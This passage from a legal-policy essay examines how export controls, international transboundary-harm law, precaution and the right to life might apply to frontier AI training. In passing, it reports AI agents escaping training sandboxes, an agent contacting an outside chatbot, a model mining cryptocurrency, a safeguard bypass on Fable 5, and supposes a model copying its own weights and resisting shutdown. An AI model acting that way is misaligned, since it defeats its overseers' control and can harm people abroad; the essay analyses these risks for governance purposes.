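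The trial doesn't rule out a substantial effect, because so few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds on the core tasks. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating it as a worst case, because the novices had little practice with AI and the models have since changed. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* reports that SecureBio and RAND later went through the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. If bad advice was part of what held the participants back, better models may remove that obstacle.

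Developers are more worried about their newer models. In its September 2026 system card, which reports the model's test results, Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic calls this threshold CB-1 and, according to its transparency page, treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having reached it too. It judges, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

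The second threshold, CB-2, used to cover AI that could "significantly help" such an effort and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic says its models may give significant help but do not meet the new wording. To MCNAIR's knowledge, according to its outside review, the most recent automated test for CB-2 dates from May, before Mythos 5.1 existed. Anthropic has little to gain from announcing that its product could help make a weapon, so the CB-1 finding is fairly credible, but it does have an interest in finding that its models fall short of CB-2.

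OpenAI's tests have become more practical too. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one that measures how much of a laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone, including editing the DNA of three harmless organisms. But the laboratory is simulated, and Hong and colleagues suspect that tests on a computer overstate what models achieve in a real one.

The harm from a theft also depends on who the thief is. Anyone able to break into a frontier developer is unlikely to be a novice. A state that steals a model may already employ weapons scientists, so it is more likely to gain in hacking or in catching up with a rival. A novice would benefit mainly if the thief sold or published the file.

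A stolen model also adds only what the thief could not get elsewhere. In June 2026 a group of security experts asked the US government to lift its restrictions on Anthropic's newest models. They accepted that the models could find software flaws and write working attacks, but said that other models had comparable abilities and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind (iTnews, *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*). On that view, a thief gains only a few months, though those months may still matter. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between finding a flaw and confirming an attack on it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours, and that defences against biological threats take longer to build.

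This evidence is enough for reasonable scientific plausibility. The CB-1 finding concerns grave harm and comes from the party best placed to know. But the trial makes it hard to call that harm likely, at least for novices using 2025 models.

### Export law and the making of weights

Governments already regulate technology that has no physical form. The US Commerce Department's export rules cover knowledge and files as well as goods. Rozenshtein explains that if a company shares controlled knowledge with a foreigner in the United States, the rules treat this as an export to the foreigner's own country. Lawyers call this a deemed export.

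In January 2025 the Biden administration added model weights to the control list. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a licence, with exceptions, to export the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The threshold measured training, but the rule applied only when weights crossed a border or reached a foreign person, so a company could train a model of any size. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, saying that it had stifled innovation, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

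The order of 12 June 2026 went further by covering use of the models as well as their weights. Commerce told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 was already in public use, although press accounts sometimes describe the withdrawal as holding back a release.

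Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence from that moment on. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly for exports of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the letter cited an existing export regulation and a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Harvard Law Review points out that the regulation deals with military intelligence in a defined set of countries, whereas the order applied to foreigners of every nationality.

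Rozenshtein reports that the government believed a trusted partner had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that the technique revealed minor flaws which other public models could also find. Commerce soon exempted some named organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

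The order's legal basis is doubtful. A user sends a question and receives an answer but never sees the weights, and the Commerce Department itself said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. According to the Harvard Law Review, the department will probably argue that distillation makes access equivalent to release. But the same export rules do not treat sharing a program's machine-readable form as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

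The Commerce Department acted on disputed evidence before anyone had suffered harm, as precautionary law is supposed to allow. But it published no finding on how grave or plausible the threat was, and it did not have to show that a worldwide shutdown was proportionate. Ted Lieu, a congressman who has proposed a bill on responding to AI incidents, called the use of an export statute awkward, according to Mandiner, a Hungarian news site.

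None of these rules forbids a company to train a model in its own country, but they can affect who trains models and with what hardware. Rozenshtein notes that a control on weights would cover employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. If it applied to a model still in training, the developer would need licences for many of its engineers. Chip controls limit training abroad, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to cover foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely, which could include a foreign company that rents chips to train a model. But an American company exports nothing if it trains a model in the United States with American staff and keeps it there.

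The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, objects that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment with serial numbers, and a copied file has none. This is a good reason to doubt controls on weights that are already circulating. It also supports controls earlier, when a model's weights are still in a few guarded buildings, because that is the only time a physical barrier can contain them.

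### The dual-use objection

A training run produces one set of weights, in which medical knowledge and weapons knowledge are mixed together. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that the capabilities that speed up drug discovery can also make dangerous viruses cheaper and easier to develop. A government that prevents the run to keep the weapons knowledge from being produced therefore gives up the medical knowledge too.

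Beneficial and harmful uses of a model can be hard to separate. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models for work that could have supported biological weapons. The users were working scientists, and the company said it could not assert that they intended harm (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*). One of them exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*). Such research can help to identify natural strains that might cause a pandemic, or help someone to create such a strain.

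Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported in August that specialised AI had helped to design complete genomes for viruses that kill bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* explains that fairly lightweight models can do this kind of work. A limit on large training runs would therefore miss part of the danger, and it would also sacrifice some medical benefits.

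This is a serious argument against a ban on training but a weak one against guarding the weights, because guarding a model does not make it less useful for discovering drugs. Dual use is even a reason to guard them, since a developer that holds the only copy can give vetted researchers more freedom, block others and close accounts. A thief, or anyone who downloads released weights, can remove those controls. The controls are imperfect even in the developer's hands. Singh reports one case in which an intermediary platform sent the questions Claude rejected to more permissive models, and its operator returned under new identities after a ban.

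Supporters of open weights reply that defenders need capable models too. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made this argument in a July 2026 letter. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on closed models wrongly flagged its work as hacking and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. This example supports some access for defenders, but it doesn't show that developers should leave their most capable weights poorly protected.

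### Code as speech and the freedom of research

American developers also have a constitutional argument from the encryption disputes of the 1990s. Export rules required Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that source code is expression and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new ruling. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That decision still stands, but it leaves room for regulation, since a court must also consider what the code can do when it runs.

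Weights are a harder case than source code, which programmers read and discuss. Nobody reads billions of numbers to learn what another person thinks, but researchers do study weights, and a court might regard publishing them as part of a scientific exchange. According to the Harvard Law Review, one plaintiff has already challenged the June order, arguing that Fable 5 and its answers are informational material, which a related sanctions law exempts.

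The two encryption cases concerned people who wanted to publish. Even if weights are speech, those cases help a developer most when it wants to release its weights, a step nobody can undo, and much less when it trains a model and keeps it secret. A developer could answer that a government must not suppress speech by forbidding people to create it, and American courts have accepted a similar argument about filming the police in public. But a rule about guarding files or testing a model does not restrict any message, and the government could defend it by pointing to what the model can do.

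International law protects research more directly. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights commits states to respect the freedom indispensable for scientific research. Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights provides that scientific research "shall be free of constraint". A large training run may well count as research, even if its purpose is commercial, because developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do.

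Neither right is absolute. The covenant allows limits set by law to promote the general welfare, and the same article gives everyone a right to benefit from scientific progress, which a developer could cite against a ban. In 2020 the UN committee that monitors the covenant endorsed precaution against unacceptable harm where science is uncertain, but said it should not hinder beneficial progress. The EU Charter requires any limit to have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and be proportionate. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. The United States, where many of the leading developers are based, signed the covenant but never ratified it.

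A duty to protect weights would probably pass these tests, because it leaves researchers free to choose what they study. A ban on training above a certain size would need much stronger evidence, and a government would have to explain why better security was not enough.

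## The International Law Commission's test of physical consequences

When a government requires its AI developers to guard their model weights, it protects people in other countries as well as its own. But a foreign government can insist on that protection only if international law gives it a claim. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) is the most detailed account of what states owe one another for dangerous activities in their territory. The Commission is a UN body of legal experts that drafts and codifies international law. The 19 articles cover lawful activities that risk "causing significant transboundary harm through their physical consequences". Whether they cover training depends largely on the meaning of "their physical consequences".

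### From the Trail smelter to the 2001 articles

In the 1920s and 1930s, a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, gave off sulphur dioxide that drifted across the border and damaged farms and forests in Washington State. Canada and the United States took the dispute to arbitration. In its final award in 1941, the tribunal held that no state may permit the use of its territory in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the consequences are serious and clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. A private company owned the smelter, but the tribunal made Canada responsible for ensuring that it did not cause such injury.

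That helps a claim about training, which would also concern private companies. But the tribunal required clear and convincing evidence, which leaves little room for precaution. The United States could point to damaged crops, and the tribunal had a scientific study it thought was probably the most thorough ever made of an area polluted by industrial smoke. Nobody has comparable evidence about a frontier model.

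The Commission adopted its articles in May 2001 and recommended that the UN General Assembly base a treaty on them (International Law Commission, *Fifty-third Session (2001)*). Pemmaraju (2023), who led the work on the articles to completion as the Commission's special rapporteur, writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the Assembly took note of them. In 2015 the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* still listed no treaty based on them.

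States are therefore bound by the duty behind the text, but not by the text itself. In 1996 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) confirmed that states must ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states. A court can enforce that duty even if it treats a particular article as only a proposal. Proposals can also become law. Pemmaraju cites a commentator who saw compulsory impact assessment as a "progressive trend", and in 2010 the ICJ accepted it as a requirement of general international law for industrial projects that might seriously affect a neighbouring state.

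### What counts as a physical consequence

The Commission explains the phrase in paragraphs 16 and 17 of its commentary on Article 1. To keep the subject manageable, it left out harm caused by monetary, socio-economic and similar policies. If a central bank raises interest rates and a neighbouring country's economy shrinks, the articles do not apply, even though the damage may be large and easy to foresee. They cover an activity only if the activity itself has a physical quality and the harm results from that quality.

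A June 2001 draft (paragraphs 18 and 19) was stricter. It required the consequence to arise "in response to a natural law" and "not from an intervening policy decision" (International Law Commission, 2001). The commentary that the Commission adopted about two months later contains neither phrase. A lawyer arguing that the articles cover AI would cite the deletion, but the Commission kept the example that the stricter words had introduced.

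That example is a stockpile of weapons. Storing weapons does not entail using them in a war, so damage done in a war is not a physical consequence of storing them. But explosives can go off by accident, and this "inherent risk of disastrous misadventure" brings the stockpile within the articles. A similar accident happened with chemicals in 1986, when a fire at a warehouse of the Swiss company Sandoz polluted the Rhine. Switzerland acknowledged that it had failed to prevent the accident through adequate regulation.

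The articles cover the same depot for one kind of harm but not for another. Whether training passes the test therefore depends on how a training run would hurt someone abroad.

### Emissions, runaway agents and stolen weights

A training run uses electricity, and if a gas turbine generates it, the exhaust can blow across a border. The exhaust passes the test for the same reason the smelter's fumes would. The neighbouring state would still have to show that the harm was *significant*, which the Commission defines as more than detectable but not necessarily serious. The harm must be a real detriment, for example to health or farming, and measurable by objective standards. A power plant close to a border might cause that much harm, but a distant one probably would not.

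Carbon dioxide is harder to fit under the test, because it spreads everywhere and any one plant contributes very little. Pemmaraju recounts that when the Commission considered covering harm to the global commons in 1996, its members understood that damage to the environment itself, without measurable effects on a particular state, did not fit the topic easily. In any case, the turbine would give off the same exhaust if the computers were streaming films instead of training a model, and the remedy would be a filter or a cleaner source of power.

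Whether the test covers an agent that damages computers abroad is disputed. Suppose an agent in reinforcement learning gets out of its sandbox, as agents did in 2025 and 2026, and this time disables machines in another country. Article 2 counts harm to property as well as to people and the environment. The agent's commands travel through cables as signals and change the state of the equipment, and no person makes a decision between the command and the damage. Since reinforcement learning works by letting the agent try things, the risk arises from the nature of the activity, as it does with explosives.

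A sceptic would reply that the Commission had fumes and explosions in mind, where the damage comes from the properties of a substance, whereas a command does damage because of the information in it. An interest-rate decision also reaches foreign banks as electrical signals and changes the figures in their systems, so if signals were enough to meet the test, the exclusion of monetary policy would have almost no effect.

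The objection is good, but it proves only that the medium cannot be the test. A more workable test is whether other people must react before anyone is hurt. A rise in interest rates does harm because lenders and employers change their plans. A command that stops a water pump can do harm without any such reaction, so an agent that issued one should meet the test. Copying private files or using a stranger's password is more doubtful, because the harm is lost secrecy and is harder to measure. The known incidents are mostly of this milder kind, and those that clearly happened during training fall well short of significant harm. A break-in at a company in the same country would not count, however serious, because the articles cover only harm that crosses a border.

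Stolen weights resemble the stockpile used in a war. A thief has to take them, and someone has to decide to use them for harm, before they hurt anyone. Weights have no property comparable to explosiveness and can sit on a disk indefinitely without injuring anyone. METR's comparison with a pathogen laboratory is still a good argument for security, but it fails on this point because a leaked virus can infect the first person it reaches, while leaked weights need computers and someone to run them.

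The claim probably fails, because the stockpile example puts deliberate use by others outside the articles. This is so even though a criminal's decision is arguably not a *policy* decision, and the Commission dropped those words anyway. The answer would be different for a model that copied its own weights out of the company and went on acting. No thief would be involved, so the case would legally be much closer to the runaway agent than to the theft.

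### Low odds, new risks and the duty to look

For harm that passes the physical test, the remaining requirements are fairly easy to meet. Article 2 combines probability with magnitude, so it covers both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. The Commission associates low-probability disasters with *ultrahazardous* activities, whose danger rarely materialises but can be grave when it does. This standard is less demanding than the South Australian reading of "threat" as likelihood. It fits loss of control over a model, which could be disastrous though nobody has shown it to be likely. The Commission gives no figure for how low the probability may be, and a court would struggle to apply one to AI because expert estimates rest on so little evidence.

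Whether an activity carries a risk depends on what a properly informed observer knew, or ought to have known, when it took place. A developer's confidence in its own sandbox does not settle the question. A properly informed observer knew much less about the danger from training at the start of 2025 than after the incidents of 2026. Under the same test, a state is not judged in hindsight, because harm alone does not prove that there was a risk if nobody could have been aware of it.

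An activity that was safe at first can later come within the articles. The Commission gives the examples of a reservoir that an earthquake has made dangerous and a structure in which new scientific knowledge has revealed a weakness. Training could come within the articles in either way. A developer may move from pretraining on stored text to reinforcement learning with tools, or researchers may find that a widely used kind of sandbox leaks. A government that had found a training programme harmless would then have to examine it again.

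Under Article 3, states also have a continuing obligation to take appropriate measures to identify activities that carry a risk of significant harm. This may be the most useful provision for AI, because a government cannot know what happens in a laboratory unless it requires notice, tests or inspections. It is also among the least burdensome for developers, since a government could register large training runs without stopping any.

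Article 6 obliges the state to require prior authorisation for any activity within the articles, and for any major change in such an activity, such as the large-scale use of new technology. Activities already under way need authorisation too, although the state may allow a period of adjustment. Under Article 7, the decision must be based on an assessment of the possible harm abroad. The articles would therefore provide an official decision that a court can review, which precautionary law often lacks in the case of training.

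The duty falls mainly on the state where the activity takes place. If an American company trained a model in a data centre in the Gulf, the host country would have to comply, even though it might know much less about the model than the developer. If the United States also had jurisdiction over the training, it would share the duty. Developing countries objected to a similar result in the 1980s, after the disaster at an American-controlled chemical plant in Bhopal, India. Pemmaraju explains that an early proposal made the host state accountable only if it "knew or had means of knowing" of the risk. Under a later version, the state was presumed to know unless there was evidence to the contrary, but this did not satisfy the developing countries. Under the final commentary, the test is whether the state knew or should have known, and more is expected of a rich state with a developed administration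 than of a poor one.

### What an affected state can demand

Even where the articles apply, they require only due diligence. When private companies carry out the activity, the state must set up suitable regulation and enforce it. If the state does so and a model still causes damage abroad, the state has not broken its duty. The articles therefore reach training by requiring governments to regulate it, and they leave governments a wide choice of rules.

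National custom does not set the standard, however. The Commission illustrates this with the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, over warships that private British yards had built for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. Britain defined due diligence as the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The United States wanted diligence in proportion to the magnitude of the matter, and the tribunal leaned towards the American view. It criticised Britain for overlooking its obligation to amend insufficient laws. By the same reasoning, a government could not excuse inaction on training by saying its legislature had given it no powers.

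The *Alabama* case is poor authority for a general duty to keep dangerous products away from people who would misuse them, such as those who steal model weights. Britain had to pay for what others did with a ship built on its territory, but only because it had breached its duties as a neutral in a war, under rules that Britain and the United States had agreed for the arbitration.

States that might suffer harm can ask for information and take part in designing the safeguards, but they have no veto. The *Pulp Mills* case shows how little this may achieve. Uruguay authorised mills on a river it shares with Argentina without first informing the two countries' joint commission. In 2010 the ICJ found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duty to cooperate but not the substantive rules on pollution, and held that declaring the breach was a sufficient remedy. According to Pemmaraju, the judgment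 confirmed that a duty to negotiate does not let the other state block a project. A country that objected to American training runs could hope for notice and consultation, or perhaps a judgment that it should have received them. To get a judgment, it would first need a court with jurisdiction, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

Under the articles, if states cannot settle a dispute, either can demand an impartial fact-finding commission, with a member from each side and a chair who is a national of neither. This would suit disputes over frontier training rather well, because they are largely about facts that only the developer can see, such as what an agent did and how quickly staff responded. But no state is bound to accept such a commission until it agrees to one by treaty.

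### Corfu Channel and cyberspace

The Commission used the test of physical consequences to limit the scope of a drafting project. It did not hold that states may ignore other kinds of harm they allow, and an older rule is not limited to physical consequences.

In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The ICJ did not establish who had laid the mines. It held in 1949 that they could not have been laid without Albania's knowledge, and that Albania should have warned the ships. In its commentary on authorisation, the Commission quotes the general principle from the judgment, that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". The principle does not require the harm to be physical, although it was in this case.

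The principle could therefore cover an agent that attacks foreign computers, even if lawyers decided that a command has no physical quality. It could also cover thieves who run a stolen model, although the duty would then fall on the state where they operate. The state that trained the model would be responsible only if its own territory was used for the attack.

The knowledge requirement is the main obstacle. The court allowed Britain to prove knowledge indirectly, but it refused to presume that a state knows about every unlawful act on its territory. After the incidents of 2026, a government knows in general that agents in training sometimes escape. It remains unclear whether that is enough or whether the government must know that a particular run is going wrong. OpenAI's agent briefly exchanged messages with an outside chatbot in September 2026, and no government could have learned of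 it in time to intervene.

States also disagree about whether the principle binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts, which included the United States, Russia and China, agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow the use of their territory for internationally wrongful acts committed with information technology. The Netherlands in 2019, and Germany and Japan in 2021, said that due diligence is a legal obligation in cyberspace. The United States replied in 2021 that it had not identified the state practice or the belief in a legal duty that would support such a rule. The United Kingdom also saw too little state practice to establish a specific customary rule for cyberspace.

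The American position matters most for training because many of the leading developers are in the United States. If the United States persistently refuses to accept a customary rule, the rule can still form among other states, but they may not be able to hold the United States to it. Even governments that accept the duty usually say it requires them to take feasible steps against an operation they know about, which is much narrower than supervising every training run that might lead to one.

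### Precaution as part of due diligence

Due diligence and precaution began as separate ideas, but the Commission joined them in 2001. In paragraph 14 of its commentary on Article 3, it wrote that prevention could involve measures taken "by way of abundant caution", even without full scientific certainty, and cited Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. This fits awkwardly with its statement in paragraph 18 that the degree of harm should be foreseeable. The two are compatible if a state can foresee that something may cause grave harm without knowing how it would do so or how likely that is. Loss of control over a model is arguably a risk of that kind.

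International judges have since strengthened the link. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised on the duties of states that sponsor companies to explore and mine the deep seabed. The mining regulations already required precaution, but in paragraph 131 the Chamber went further and called the precautionary approach an integral part of the general obligation of due diligence, so the duty extends to plausible but unproven risks. In paragraph 117 the Chamber also said that measures that once satisfied due diligence may no longer do so in light of new knowledge, and that riskier activities call for a stricter standard.

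A sponsoring state is closer to a mining company than the United States is to an AI developer, because the company cannot work in the international seabed without a sponsor. In its May 2024 advisory opinion on greenhouse gases and the sea, the full tribunal removed this limitation by linking precaution with the due diligence that every party to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea owes for activities under its jurisdiction or control (paragraph 242). Insufficient evidence about how likely or severe the harm would be does not excuse a state that ignores the risk.

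The ICJ took the same approach in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It treated precaution as an element of due diligence (paragraphs 293 and 294) and applied it to the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. Customary law binds states that have never signed the relevant treaties, so this is the broadest of the opinions. None of them is binding, but national and international courts take such opinions seriously.

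The opinions have limited application to training because they concern environmental protection. The 2011 and 2024 opinions deal with the marine environment, and the 2025 opinion deals with the climate system and other parts of the environment. Precaution also mattered little in the climate opinions, because the judges relied on a strong scientific consensus about greenhouse gases. They did not have to decide how much a state must do about a danger whose existence experts dispute.

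The emissions from a data centre's power supply clearly fall within this case law, though most of them are a matter for ordinary prevention. Precaution would make a difference in the case of a runaway agent, where the law is least settled. If damage to computers is a physical consequence, a court could apply the reasoning of 2011 fairly directly, although it would have to extend that reasoning from the environment to property and people. If it is not, the injured state must rely on *Corfu Channel*, and its claim depends on what the other government knew. No international court has said that precaution, which exists for cases in which nobody yet knows enough, can replace the knowledge that *Corfu Channel* requires.

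## The claim that international precaution already covers AI development

Under the International Law Commission's rules, a state that fears another country's AI must show a physical consequence. Under *Corfu Channel*, it must show what the other government knew. Druzin and colleagues, who are law professors in Hong Kong, propose a route that requires neither. Their argument that states already have a duty to regulate AI has four premises:

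1. Precaution is a general principle of international law.
2. It has spread from the environment to health and to dangerous technology.
3. The alarm among AI experts amounts to a threat of serious or irreversible damage.
4. States must protect the right to life, and when a threat to life is grave but uncertain, they must apply precaution.

If the argument holds, nobody needs to negotiate a new treaty, and a government that ignores the danger is already breaking international law.

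### Whether precaution binds every state

A rule usually has to be custom or a general principle of law to bind states that have joined no relevant treaty. Custom is what states widely do because they believe the law requires it. General principles are listed as a separate source of law in the statute of the International Court of Justice. Druzin and colleagues point to broad state practice and a long list of treaties, most of them on the environment.

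The treaties provide weaker support than their number suggests. Kanehara (2024), in *Applicability of the Precautionary Principle Reconsidered*, notes that the climate and ozone treaties provide for "precautionary measures", not the precautionary principle. A government can agree to cut particular gases early without accepting a general rule about scientific uncertainty. Many scholars nevertheless accept that such a rule exists. Sirinskiene (2009), in *The Status of Precautionary Principle*, finds enough state practice and belief in a legal duty to establish a general customary rule. *The principles of prevention and precaution in international law* describes precaution's "meteoric rise" within a decade from an idea known to a few specialists to a general principle.

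Trade judges have twice declined to decide whether precaution is a binding principle of international law. In *Hormones*, the United States and Canada challenged a European ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The European Communities, now the EU, argued that precaution was a customary rule or at least a general principle of law. The United States called it an "approach", and Canada called it an emerging principle. In 1998 the WTO Appellate Body wrote that taking a position was unnecessary and "probably imprudent". It added that the principle, at least outside environmental law, "still awaits authoritative formulation".

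Eight years later, in *Biotech*, the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged Europe's delays in approving genetically modified crops. Europe argued that precaution had by then become a "fully-fledged and general principle of international law". The WTO panel replied that Europe had not explained whether this phrase meant custom, general principles of law or both. The panel knew of no authoritative decision by an international court that recognised precaution as either. It also found the principle's definition unsettled, and it left the principle's legal status undecided.

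Druzin and colleagues use the same phrase, and some of the authorities they cite for it concern custom while others concern general principles. But the law has moved in their favour since 2006. In 2011 the seabed chamber noted a trend towards making precaution part of customary law. The ICJ has also treated precaution as part of due diligence, so it matters less whether precaution is labelled custom or a general principle. The first premise is now fairly strong for environmental harm.

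### Whether it extends beyond the environment

The second premise is harder to defend. Druzin and colleagues rely on a textbook by the international lawyers Philippe Sands and Jacqueline Peel, which describes widespread support for precaution across many subjects and a role for it outside environmental law. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Arie Trouwborst, another specialist, reached the opposite conclusion in 2007, finding that in general international law the principle is "restricted to the environment".

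Trouwborst holds that states must act whenever there are reasonable grounds for concern about serious or irreversible environmental harm. His *Prevention, Precaution, Logic and Law* (2009) even concludes that precaution has absorbed the older principle of prevention in environmental law. He has no obvious motive for keeping precaution narrow, so his limiting it to environmental harm deserves some weight. Judge Cançado Trindade, whom Druzin and colleagues cite for the view that precaution may oblige states to act, drew a similar boundary. His separate opinion in the ICJ's *Pulp Mills* case listed precaution among principles "proper to International Environmental Law".

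Both sides can be right because they answer different questions. Sands and Peel describe where precaution plays a role, while Trouwborst asks what binds states when no treaty applies. Precaution applies to food safety, chemicals and genetically modified organisms because states wrote it into agreements on those subjects. None of those agreements covers the training of a model. In *Artegodan*, the EU's General Court extended precaution to health and consumer safety, but as a principle of EU law.

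The food safety agreement also shows how limited such a provision can be. Article 5.7 allows a state to adopt provisional measures when the scientific evidence is insufficient, but does not require it to do so.

Druzin and colleagues' second argument for breadth is that precaution was always meant to protect people. The Rio Declaration places human beings at the centre of its concerns, and states declared in Stockholm in 1972 that the natural and the man-made environment are both essential to the right to life. The WTO Appellate Body gave this argument some support in *Hormones*, where it wrote that responsible governments commonly act with prudence where there is a risk of irreversible, "e.g. life-terminating", damage to human health. It would be strange if the law demanded caution to save a fish stock but not to save humanity, which is a good reason for states to extend the principle but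 does not prove that they have.

### Whether expert alarm is evidence of a threat

Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey as evidence of a threat. More than a third of the researchers who responded thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Druzin and colleagues add that these respondents put the chance of human extinction at 10% or higher, but the footnote for that figure also cites a second survey, so the two numbers may come from different people.

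Proponents of this claim compare the position of AI experts with that of small island states in the climate negotiations. In 1991 Vanuatu's ambassador to the UN said that his country could not wait for conclusive proof: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." The comparison works well for irreversibility but less well for evidence, because climate scientists could already measure the carbon dioxide in the air and explain how it traps heat.

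The seabed chamber required only "plausible indications of potential risks" and did not say what form they must take. A survey can show that concern extends well beyond a fringe, which is useful under Preston's test because it allows a minority view if the hypothesis behind it is methodical. But a survey of this kind does not show the respondents' reasons, and anyone who thinks a catastrophe is merely possible can agree that AI *could* cause one.

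*Hormones* helps distinguish a threat from speculation, although the judges were interpreting a trade agreement. The WTO Appellate Body held that a risk assessment must address whether harm is possible, not whether it is probable, and need not establish a minimum level of risk. Assessors may also consider how people actually live and work, as well as laboratory findings. These holdings favour precaution about AI, but the Appellate Body agreed that the theoretical uncertainty that always remains does not count. Europe lost because its ban did not rest on an adequate risk assessment. Its scientific evidence was too general to address residues in the meat of treated cattle specifically. A survey about AI as a whole is likewise too general as evidence about a particular kind of training run.

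The article's better evidence is an account of how the harm could happen. It draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that a sufficiently intelligent system, whatever its goal, would have reason to avoid being switched off, protect that goal from changes and acquire resources. This was largely theory when he proposed it. ROME's cryptocurrency mining looks like a small case of acquiring resources, though it is very far from resisting control. Together, Bostrom's hypothesis and the logs of 2025 and 2026 are a plausible indication of risk. The surveys add some support but could not support the premise alone.

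The 10% figure is also hard to use in an argument for precaution. Under Preston's distinction, a reliable probability would call for prevention instead, and a guess is little evidence of a threat. Druzin and colleagues mostly treat the likelihood as unknown, which is easier to defend.

### The right to life

The argument could still succeed on its fourth premise even if Trouwborst is right, because human rights treaties are not confined to the environment. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights both forbid states to take life arbitrarily and oblige them to protect people's lives from other dangers. The prohibition binds governments, not companies, so it has little effect on a private developer. The duty to protect matters more because a government must sometimes regulate companies to fulfil it.

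In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person's life. A claim about AI would fail that test. Druzin and colleagues reply that the test is for law enforcement cases, and that the court requires less certainty of danger when the activity itself is dangerous. The court has applied the duty to protect life to a waste tip and a reservoir. The state must regulate the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities.

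These cases involved too little uncertainty to support the argument. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), an expert report had warned the authorities of the danger of a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish dump about two years before one killed 39 people there, so the failure was one of ordinary prevention.

The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, comes closer to precaution. Its General Comment No. 36 extended the duty to "reasonably foreseeable threats", even if nobody dies. It also endorsed the precautionary approach, but when discussing environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), the Committee considered a threat to islanders from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years away. It found that Australia had violated their rights to private life and culture, but not their right to life.

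Druzin and colleagues extend these sources to AI by relying on the rule that courts should interpret rights in a way that gives them practical effect. Yuval Shany, the lead author of the General Comment, said that a state which ignores the causes of a threat is closing the stable door after the horse has bolted. Druzin and colleagues infer that the right to life requires precaution against any large-scale, grave and uncertain threat. This reading is reasonable, and a court could adopt it. But Druzin and colleagues concede that the human rights system has yet to deal with AI as a danger to human existence, so the premise is a proposal about how the law should develop.

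### *Tătar* and a danger that threatens everyone

*Tătar v. Romania* (2009) is the European case that most directly supports this claim. A father and son lived near a gold-processing plant in Baia Mare that used cyanide. In January 2000 a dam there burst, and contaminated water flowed through several rivers into the Danube. The father and son blamed the plant for worsening the son's asthma. The court held that they had not proved this, but it cited the precautionary principle and still ruled against Romania, because the authorities had failed to assess the risks properly and inform the public.

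The applicants therefore won without proving that the plant had made anyone ill. A government that had never examined the risks of frontier training would be open to a similar complaint, which it could meet by assessing those risks, without stopping any training. However, the case concerned the right to private and family life, not the right to life. The plant also handled a known poison next to people's homes, and an accident had already happened.

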